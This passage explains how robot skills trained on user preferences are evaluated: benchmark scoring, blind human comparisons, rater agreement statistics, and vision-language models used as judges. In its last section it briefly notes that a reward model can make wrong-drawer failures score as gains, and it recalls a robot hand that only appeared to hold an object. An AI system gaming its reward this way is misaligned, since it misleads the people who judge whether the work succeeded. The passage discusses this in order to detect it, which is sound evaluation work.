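| PrefCompose | 64 | Two preferences together |
| PrefConflict | 48 | Preferences that clash with each other or with the task |
| ComprePref | Reused | Preferences implied by context |

A "task" here is one instruction in one scene, paired with one preference or none. The same mug on the same table can therefore appear in several of the 312 tasks.

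Software generated the 40,800 demonstrations. A vision-language model first edited the scene as little as possible so that the preference applied, then wrote one plan with the preference and one without. Each step used a movement from a library. A person demonstrated each movement once, and a motion planner turned the demonstration's key points into many variants with random starting positions. A profile changed the plan, a skill preference changed the choice of movement (such as picking by the handle), and a motion preference changed the path. For "speed up", the planner used fewer intermediate points.

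The scoring method depends on the type of preference. For motion preferences, a program computes a quantity from the path, such as its distance from the stove. For skill preferences, the program examines key moments of the motion, and a vision-language model checks images for details such as where the gripper touches the mug. For profiles, the program checks which objects the robot handled.

Each rollout then receives a mark d of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1. Li and colleagues chose the boundaries from statistics of the recorded motions and by inspection. Since there is no mark of 1/2, a rollout near the middle boundary can gain or lose half a point over a tiny difference. Satisfaction is the average mark, with failed tasks counting as 0:

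satisfaction = Σ G_n d_n / N

Two groups of people checked samples of the demonstrations and marks, and initially disagreed on 11.8% of them. Respondents in the 15-person survey also rated how closely the demonstrations resembled human behaviour, averaging 9.11 out of 10. The average for profiles was 9.93, so nearly every answer must have been a 10. Ratings this high leave little room to detect flaws. The survey also had no question about whether a rollout with full marks would satisfy the person who stated the preference.

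### Results without preference training

Li and colleagues ran six VLAs that had not been trained on the preferences. In each cell for a preference type, the first percentage is task success and the second is satisfaction.

| Model | No preference: success | Motion | Skill | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.0 / 7.3 | 64.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.9 |
| π0-fast | 86.9 | 80.0 / 27.6 | 73.1 / 18.3 | 17.7 / 17.7 |
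| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 / 24.4 | 100.0 / 25.0 | 19.1 / 19.1 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 / 20.7 | 76.9 / 11.5 | 9.8 / 9.8 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.7 / 4.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.0 / 10.2 | 71.8 / 3.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The strongest model, π0.5, completed 97.5% of the motion-preference tasks, with a satisfaction score of 24.4%. That score could mean that about a quarter of its rollouts complied with the preference, or that nearly every successful rollout received the lowest partial mark, 1/4.

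The scores fit the second reading. Dividing satisfaction by success gives the average mark of a successful rollout, which is 0.25 for π0.5 on both motion and skill preferences, for π0-fast on skill preferences, and for SmolVLA on motion preferences. If each successful rollout had received either full marks or zero, a quarter of them would have had to receive full marks in all four cases. A uniform mark of 1/4 is a simpler explanation, and it agrees with Li and colleagues' conclusion that π0.5 completes these tasks while ignoring the preferences.

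The appendix on human review describes who checked the marks but doesn't define what earns each one. Finishing the task doesn't guarantee a mark of 1/4, since several models averaged less than that on their successful rollouts. A table of how many rollouts received each mark would resolve this.

The paper also reports a combined satisfaction score for all preferences, 37.9% for π0.5. This is higher than the model's score on any of the three preference types, so it can't be an average of those scores over the same rollouts. Three other models show the same discrepancy, so the scores by type are safer to quote.

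### Results after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on the demonstrations with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. For motion preferences, satisfaction rose from 24.4% to 85.4%, while task success fell from 97.5% to 90.0%. For skill preferences, satisfaction rose from 25.0% to 76.7%, while task success fell from 100% to 78.9%. The average mark of a successful rollout therefore rose from 0.25 to 0.95 for motion preferences and from 0.25 to 0.97 for skill preferences.

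The comparison covers three training recipes: preference data alone, preference data mixed with ordinary LIBERO data, and LIBERO data followed by preference data. The last column of the table covers requests that imply the preference, such as "Guests will use them immediately" instead of "speed up".

| Training | No preference: success | Motion: satisfaction | Skill: satisfaction | Profile: satisfaction | Implied: satisfaction |
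|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | – | 85.4% | 76.7% | 85.2% | 42.6% |
| Mixed | 91.0% | 66.1% | 89.3% | 91.3% | 70.1% |
| One after the other | 52.3% | 67.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 68.3% |
| Preferences only, unseen layouts | – | 43.4% | 26.9% | 20.6% | – |

Training on the two kinds of data in sequence made the robot worse at the tasks when nobody stated a preference. Mixing the data preserved most of that ability and helped the robot follow implied preferences, but made it worse at following motion preferences. The error margins come from repeating each evaluation ten times with the same trained model, so they don't include the differences that another training run might produce.

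On unseen layouts, with the same tasks and preferences, overall success fell from 85.0% to 37.5% and satisfaction from 82.5% to 28.4%. For skill preferences, successful rollouts still averaged a mark of 0.94, so most of the loss in satisfaction came from failed tasks. For profiles, the average mark among successful rollouts fell to 0.61, so the robot also satisfied the preference less well when it completed the task.

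The satisfaction score is 0 for every failed rollout, whether or not the robot followed the preference. A robot that takes a mug by the handle, as requested, and then drops it gets the same score as one that ignores the request and drops the mug. The difference matters to a developer because the first robot needs practice at carrying and the second needs to learn the preference. Reporting preference following over all rollouts would separate the two cases.

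Spreading a fixed total of about 2,250 demonstrations over five layouts worked better than concentrating them in two. Adding matching demonstrations that showed no preference also helped, perhaps because they show the robot which parts of a motion belong to the preference and which to the task. More data improved results on unseen layouts, but performance stayed poor when the task changed too.

### Combined and conflicting preferences

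In the combination test, the skill was trained on two preferences separately and then tested on both together. Success and satisfaction were both 25.0%, compared with 58.3% on the conditions used in training. In the reverse test, the skill was trained on preference A alone and on A and B together, then tested on B alone. It completed the task in 37.5% of rollouts, but satisfaction was 0%.

When two preferences conflicted, task success was 66.0% and preference satisfaction was 47.8%. Satisfaction was scored leniently, counting whichever preference the robot satisfied better. When the same preferences were tested without a conflict, task success was 73.0% and satisfaction was 63.4%. The robot followed one of the two conflicting preferences only 11.3 percentage points more often than the other, so neither clearly dominated.

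Other requests include a preference that conflicts with the task. The benchmark gives the task priority, but the robot completed the task in only 33.3% of these rollouts, followed the preference instead in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%. These percentages and those in the combination tests all correspond to whole numbers of rollouts out of 24. If each test had only 24 rollouts, the robot completed the task in just one more rollout than it followed the preference.

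### Preferences, robots and people outside the rules

Adding a new preference to LIBERO-PeRM takes little work if a program can measure it. Someone gives one demonstration, describes how to score the preference, and checks a few trial runs, which takes about 20 minutes for a preference that applies to five tasks. The benchmark misses preferences that nobody can describe this way. For example, a person may find the robot's movements near a baby alarming without knowing whether the speed, the height or the sound is to blame, so no rule in the benchmark will lower the score.

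The same pipeline generates both the demonstrations and the scoring rules. High satisfaction after fine-tuning therefore shows that the robot learned the pipeline's version of "by the handle". If that version includes a grip that people find awkward, the robot will learn that grip and still get a full score.

Li and colleagues tested no real robots. A simulator provides the exact position of every object. On a real robot, *CosmoH2G* obtains the gripper's path from joint sensors, which is enough to measure speed or the shape of the path. Measuring grasp height also requires the mug's position, which usually has to come from a camera. An error of 1 cm in the mug's position would push a grasp at 6 cm across the 6.83 cm threshold.

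None of the 15 people surveyed rated the trained robot's rollouts, and Li and colleagues warn against using the benchmark in place of human evaluation for real deployment. An expert can test a scoring rule by judging a few dozen rollouts without seeing their scores. Rollouts that score just above or below the threshold are the most informative, because the rule and the expert are most likely to disagree there.

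## Judging behaviour by human comparison or by a model

Many of the training methods above learn from an expert's comparisons. An expert can also use comparisons to test a finished skill, even for a preference that no scoring rule captures. In each comparison, the expert watches one rollout from each of two skills and picks the one they prefer. The share of comparisons a skill wins shows how well it suits the expert relative to the other skill.

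### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose a user asked for low grasps, and a laboratory wants to know whether this user prefers the skill after preference training to the reference policy. A fair comparison needs:

1. the same starting scene and the same request for both rollouts;
2. a rater who doesn't know which skill produced which rollout;
3. a random order, drawn afresh for each pair;
4. one written question, identical every time;
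5. "no difference" as a possible answer;
6. raters who are the people the skill should suit.

The scenes have to match because a mug jammed against a wall may allow only one grasp, whichever skill the robot uses. Hiding which skill is which keeps raters from favouring one they trained. This can fail if a rater recognises a skill by a distinctive movement pattern, such as a pause before the gripper closes, so someone who watched the training runs is a poor choice of rater.

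Allowing ties matters because forced choices can hide a preference. Suppose the user sees a difference in only 20 of 100 pairs and prefers the new skill in 16 of those. If the form forces a choice, the user guesses at random on the other 80, and the new skill ends up with about 56 wins in 100. That looks like almost no preference, even though 16 out of 20 is fairly clear.

Studies skip the last requirement most often, because experts are busy and colleagues are easier to recruit. A colleague can spot a dropped mug as well as the user can, but doesn't know what height that user considers low enough.

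### "Which is better?" and "Which is closer to what you asked for?"

The wording of the question determines what the comparison measures. Suppose a user requests a low grasp. In one rollout, the robot grasps the mug low, wobbles, and sets it down half off the plate. In the other, it grasps the mug by the rim and places it neatly in the middle of the plate. Most people would choose the second rollout if asked which is better, but they should choose the first if asked which is closer to the requested grasp.

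When raters are asked "Which is better?", they weigh task success, smoothness, speed and the requested preference together, and each rater privately decides how much each one counts. That question suits someone deciding which skill to install. To find out whether preference training worked, it is more useful to ask which rollout better matches the requested preference, ideally showing raters only pairs in which both rollouts completed the task, so that task failure doesn't affect their judgement.

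Neither question measures how often a skill does what the user wants. If one skill grasps low on request in 20% of rollouts and another in 2%, the first will win about 92% of the comparisons in which the user sees a difference, even though it fails to grasp low in 80% of rollouts. Also asking "Would you accept this one?" about each rollout takes a few more seconds and reveals the high failure rate.

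### RoboArena: rankings from many evaluators

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) had evaluators at seven universities make 612 blind comparisons of seven general-purpose policies on real robots. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random and gave the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran both policies from closely matched starting positions, then gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained the choice in writing. The researchers set no fixed question and let evaluators decide what made a policy preferable.

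The usual way to turn such answers into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each policy one score. Atreya and colleagues extended it because their evaluators chose different tasks, and a task that is too hard for both policies reveals little about either. Their version is

P(A beats B) = Σ_t ν_t · σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t) · (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τ_t))

Here θ is a policy's overall ability, and t indexes groups of tasks. For each group, ν_t is the share of comparisons, τ_t is the difficulty, and ψ is a policy's extra strength or weakness. Each term is the chance that A solves the task multiplied by the chance that B does not.

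Suppose A has an ability of 1, B has an ability of 0, and neither has a special strength. On tasks of difficulty 0.5, only A succeeds 39% of the time and only B succeeds 14% of the time. On tasks of difficulty 5, these figures drop to 1.8% and 0.7%. A wins about 2.7 times as often as B at both difficulties, but both fail in nearly every comparison on the hard tasks, so far fewer comparisons are informative. The ψ terms allow a policy that is weak overall to win at particular tasks, such as folding cloth.

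The fitting program infers the groups from the answers, using 60 groups by default. Seven policies and 60 groups give 420 values of ψ to learn from only 612 answers, so the program penalises large values.

To check the ranking, Atreya and colleagues had evaluators also score the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts, and ordered the policies by average progress. The ranking from blind comparisons correlated more closely with this exhaustive ranking than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy did. The extended formula also did better than the plain one. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

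The check somewhat favours the method because the exhaustive ranking comes from the same tasks and evaluators as the comparisons, while the conventional test used other tasks. The exhaustive ranking also orders policies by progress, so agreement with it shows that the comparisons measure how far robots get in a task.

The evaluator's preference agreed with the progress scores in 89% of comparisons, so most of the ranking reflects progress. In the other 11%, the scores were equal or the evaluator preferred the robot with the lower score. Evaluators complained of sluggish movement, hesitation and repeated corrections. One preferred the robot that put an object down beside a bowl because that was a more natural place for it. These are judgments about how the robot did the task, which progress scores don't measure.

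RoboArena measures how good many evaluators think a policy is, which is different from how closely the policy matches one expert's preferences. Someone who wants a robot to move slowly around a child might like a policy that these evaluators marked down as sluggish.

### Comparing simulated videos

Comparisons on real robots are slow because a person has to reset the scene for every rollout. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang et al., 2025) runs the rollouts in simulation instead. It builds each simulated scene from a video of a real robot demonstration, using a vision-language model to identify the objects and other models to reconstruct their shapes. Six VLAs then attempt the task, and crowdworkers compare pairs of videos without knowing which VLA produced each one. The study collected over 8,500 comparisons in about a hundred scenes and hundreds of altered versions of them.

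In simulation, both rollouts can start from an identical state, which solves the problem of matching scenes. In the study, requiring a written reason for each choice also made the answers more accurate. This requirement adds little work to any comparison, including one with a single expert.

Crowdworkers could report a tie, but the ranking excludes ties. If skill A beats skill B in 60 of 100 comparisons and loses 40, the Bradley-Terry scores are the same as if A wins 6, loses 4 and ties 90. In the second case crowdworkers can hardly tell the skills apart, so a report should give the share of ties along with the ranking.

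Simulated video is better for judging preferences about paths and contact points than preferences about force. A vision-language model estimates each object's physical properties in these scenes, so a simulated sponge may not deform as a real one would. Viewers also can't feel the pressure. A user who cares how hard the robot wipes a table needs to watch it wipe a real table or touch the surface as it wipes.

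### When raters disagree

Two raters who answer at random still agree half the time if there are two equally common answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With 80% agreement on evenly split answers, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

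If each rater chooses the new skill in 90% of pairs, the two would agree 82% of the time by chance alone, so the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of −0.11. The raters may both be right that the new skill is usually better, but their agreement is no evidence that they can identify the pairs where it is worse.

Disagreement between users limits the score that any single skill can reach. Suppose two users disagree on a fifth of the pairs because they want different things. Whatever the robot does in those cases, it goes against one user's preference, so a single skill can satisfy both users at most 80% of the time and match at most 90% of their votes. A skill that scores 88% may therefore have almost no room to improve, unless it can take each user's preference as an input.

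Users who want the same thing may still disagree because they answer carelessly. If two equally careful users agree 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, each is right about 89% of the time. A skill that always did what they wanted would then win only about 89% of comparisons against one that never did.

Showing each rater some pairs twice helps to distinguish these cases. Raters who nearly always repeat their own answers but often contradict each other probably have different preferences, and averaging their votes would hide that. With a single expert, only the repeated pairs are available, and the expert's consistency on them sets the limit for agreement with that person.

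### How much a small trial can show

Many of the robot experiments above use 10 or 20 rollouts per skill. Suppose one skill grasps low in 8 of 10 rollouts and another in 5 of 10. If both skills were equally likely to grasp low, chance alone would produce a result at least this unlikely about 35% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.35), so the gap is weak evidence of a difference. If the true rates were 80% and 50%, a study would need about 45 rollouts per skill for a four-in-five chance of a p-value below 0.05.

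If the expert had no preference, each decided comparison would be a coin flip, and 20 of them would split 15 to 5 or wider, in either direction, about 4% of the time. A split of 14 to 6 or wider would occur about 12% of the time. Even with 15 wins in 20, the 95% interval for the true win rate runs from about 51% to 91%.

Comparisons take less effort than counting when the expert can see finer differences than whether the grasp was low, such as which of two low grasps leaves more of the handle free. If the expert looks only at whether the grasp was low, skills with low-grasp rates of 80% and 50% will tie in half of the pairs, so about 40 pairs are needed to get 20 decided ones. That takes nearly as many rollouts as Fisher's test.

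These calculations also assume independent trials. Ten rollouts with the mug in the same spot may just repeat one lucky success, so one rollout at each of ten positions is better evidence of how the skill will behave in a kitchen.

Checking the result after every comparison and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 makes false alarms more common. With up to 20 comparisons between two equally good skills, the chance of declaring a winner rises from 4% to about 11%. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to check robot behaviour, points to two remedies. Researchers can run a blind randomised trial with the number of rollouts fixed and reported in advance, or use a statistical test that stays valid no matter when they stop.

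A simple test of the second kind starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time the new skill wins and by 0.5 each time it loses, and declares the new skill better if the stake ever reaches 20. If the skills are equally good, the chance of this is at most 5%, however long the testing continues. After 15 wins and 5 losses the stake is 13.7, and one more win raises it to 20.5. Allowing early stopping means the test needs slightly more evidence, but a laboratory can end a hopeless or one-sided trial without wearing out the robot or the expert.

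Wan and colleagues also ask researchers to report the number of independent rollouts behind every success rate, so that readers can work out the uncertainty. A report of preferences should also include the number of ties and the number of human judges.

### Vision-language models as judges

No expert will watch thousands of pairs of rollouts, so researchers have begun to use vision-language models to compare them. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model describes a rollout's smoothness, continuity, task success and use of force from a video. Then, given two such descriptions without the videos, it answers "A" or "B". A Bradley-Terry fit turns the answers into a ranking of policies.

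The videos came from LIBERO and from a simulated copy of a real two-armed robot's workspace. For the second setting, Wang, Ruan and colleagues trained each VLA twice, once on 3,525 real demonstrations and once on simulated versions of them. Success rates in simulation differed from those on the real robot by 2.1 percentage points on average and by at most 7. However, the simulated skill is a separately trained network, so it could reach the same success rate while behaving differently, for example in how it holds a cup.

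To test the models as judges, three people compared 200 pairs of videos in each setting, and their majority vote was treated as the correct answer. The models agreed with it on an average of 82.9% of LIBERO pairs. For the copied workspace, the paper reports an average of 91.9%, but the eight models' individual figures average 90.9%. All three people gave the same answer for 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80.0% in the other, so two of them agreed about 86% of the time on average. The models' agreement with the majority is therefore fairly close to the limit set by disagreement among the people.

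The basis for this agreement is less clear. About a third of the pairs contained one success and one failure, a third two successes and a third two failures. A judge that recognised only success, and guessed when the outcomes were equal, would agree with people in about 67% of pairs. The models agreed in 82.9%, well above that, so their judgments reflect more than success alone. But judging which of two failed robots got further could account for much of the difference.

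Pairs with two successes matter most for an execution preference, and each setting had 66 of them. Wang, Ruan and colleagues don't report agreement on these pairs separately. If the LIBERO models had been right on all the other pairs, they could have reached the overall average by being right on only 48% of these. The true figure is probably higher, since the models are unlikely to have been perfect on the other pairs. Publishing agreement for each of the three groups would show the actual figure.

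The people in this test followed the same four criteria as the models, with the instruction to count smooth, steady motion in a robot's favour, rather than stating their own wishes. The agreement shows that models can apply a written standard roughly as people do. If a user wants the mug held by its handle, somebody would have to add that wish to both prompts. Otherwise the description may not mention the handle, and the second step cannot recover that detail.

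The models' rankings of the six policies closely matched their success rates. This was an easy test in the copied workspace, because three policies succeeded on the real robot in 54% to 66% of trials and the other three in 2% to 7%. The test also measures how well a judge tracks success, so a perfect judge of manner would score worse if the most successful policy were the clumsiest.

### A judge of task progress

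A model can also learn to judge from examples. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on about 180,000 examples labelled by GPT-5-mini, a larger model from OpenAI. The examples include scores from 1 to 5 for a single rollout, comparisons of two rollouts, and similar judgments of answers to questions about a video.

The labelling model's scores contradicted its own comparisons in about a fifth of the pairs in the training data, where the rollout with the lower score won the direct comparison. Wang, Zhan and colleagues treated the comparisons as more reliable and adjusted the scores to fit. If rollout X has a score of 2 and rollout Y has a score of 3, but X won the comparison, both scores become their average, 2.5, which rounds to 3. Before rounding, this is the smallest change that removes the contradiction. Any mistakes in the comparisons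 carry over to the corrected scores, as the researchers acknowledge.

They trust comparisons more than scores because comparisons fit human judgment better. On 1,000 test examples, the trained model's rank correlation with people was 0.55 for comparisons and 0.42 for scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. On a separate measure, the model agreed with people in 83.2% of rollout comparisons. The table lists this result with the other agreement figures.

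| Judge | Criterion | Possible answers | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2S-Eval, average of eight models, LIBERO | Smoothness, continuity, completion, force | A or B | 82.9% |
| R2S-Eval, average of eight models, copied workspace | Same | A or B | 90.9% |
| TrustRoboReward, 4 billion parameters | Task progress | Win, lose or tie | 83.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Task progress | Win, lose or tie | 82.4% |
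| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | Task progress | Win, lose or tie | 58.3% |

The rows with different criteria aren't directly comparable, because the videos differ and a third answer option makes agreement by chance less likely. RoboReward is also at a disadvantage because its developers trained it to give scores, not to compare.

The TrustRoboReward comparisons are about task progress, so the 83.2% figure is little evidence of how well a model judges the way a task is done. A model could reach that figure while rating a mug held by the rim the same as a mug held by the handle, as long as both ended up on the plate. Some models also have trouble judging progress. In one example, the robot was told to put an onion in a pot but put an egg there instead. The correct score was 1, but two versions of RoboReward gave it 4 and 5.

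### What an agreement rate leaves out

Wan and colleagues note that a single agreement rate does not show whether the judge or the person was wrong when they disagreed, how uncertain the rate is, or what kind of rollout it applies to. In one study they describe, the same judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between two kinds of rollout, recorded video and video generated by a neural network.

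A laboratory that wants to use a model in place of one expert therefore needs to run a small test of its own. The expert and the model could both judge the same 100 pairs of rollouts, in which both rollouts complete the task but in different ways. If they agree on 80 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate is about 71% to 87%. That may be good enough for choosing between two training recipes, but not for certifying that a robot never touches the rim of a glass.

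Random mistakes by the judge push every measured win rate towards 50%. If a skill truly wins 75% of comparisons and the judge is wrong 17% of the time regardless of which skill is better, the measured win rate is about 67%. Extra comparisons can make up for random mistakes, but not for mistakes that favour one side, such as those of a model that always rewards speed when the expert wants care.

Large numbers of automatic comparisons can make such errors look like precise results. The R2S-Eval models compared videos up to 2,000 times for each pair of policies in the copied workspace, so each video appeared about seven times. The reported 95% intervals are under two points wide on a 100-point scale, but they are calculated as if every comparison were new evidence. They also don't account for the possibility that the judge's standard differs from the expert's.

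### Position bias

A judge has a position bias if its answer depends on which rollout comes first. Wang, Ruan and colleagues tested this by swapping the order of the descriptions and asking again. The models chose the same video both times in 91.5% of cases. When two rollouts were nearly equal, the models tended to favour the one labelled A.

Suppose two skills are equally good, but the model answers "A" in 8.5% of pairs regardless of which skill is in that position. If the new skill is always A, it will win about 54% of comparisons. Over 2,000 comparisons, that would look like firm evidence of an improvement. The researchers assigned the positions at random, which brings the expected win rate back to 50%.

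Asking a model in both orders is better than randomising the order, if the budget allows the extra queries. If the answer changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie, so ties are possible even when each answer must be "A" or "B". Human raters can have position biases too, but an expert who has just seen a pair will remember it, so random order is the practical remedy for them.

### When the judge also trained the skill

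Grading a finished skill with the same model that supplied its training reward is circular. A reward model that made wrong-drawer failures more common, as in the earlier experiments, would score those failures as an improvement.

An agreement rate from before training doesn't protect against this. The judge may agree with people on ordinary rollouts and fail on the unusual ones that training has made common. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the first and last versions of the skill with both the training judge and a panel of judges that played no part in training, then taking the ratio

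gain according to the panel / gain according to the training judge

If the training judge's average score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and the panel's rises from 0.50 to 0.56, the ratio is 0.2, meaning the panel confirms only a fifth of the apparent gain. A negative ratio means the panel judged the skill to be worse while its training reward rose. The ratio is unreliable when the training judge's score barely rises, so the survey recommends reporting both score changes as well.

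The panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. TrustRoboReward was trained on GPT-5-mini's labels, so using GPT-5-mini to grade a skill trained with TrustRoboReward would be a weak check. Models from different developers are better, but they may still share a bias, such as scoring smooth motion highly regardless of what the user asked for.

As a final check, Wang, Zhan and colleagues had three people compare generated videos of robot tasks. The videos came from a model optimised once with their own reward model and once with RoboReward. Videos from the version trained with their reward model won about 69% of 68 comparisons. The test involved no physical robot, but the judges were independent of the reward.

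An expert who supplied the comparisons for training can grade the finished skill without the same circularity, because the skill is meant to match that person's judgment. The expert can still be fooled by what the camera doesn't show, as with the robot hand that only appeared to hold an object. Grading should therefore use new scenes and, where possible, a view the expert did not have during training.
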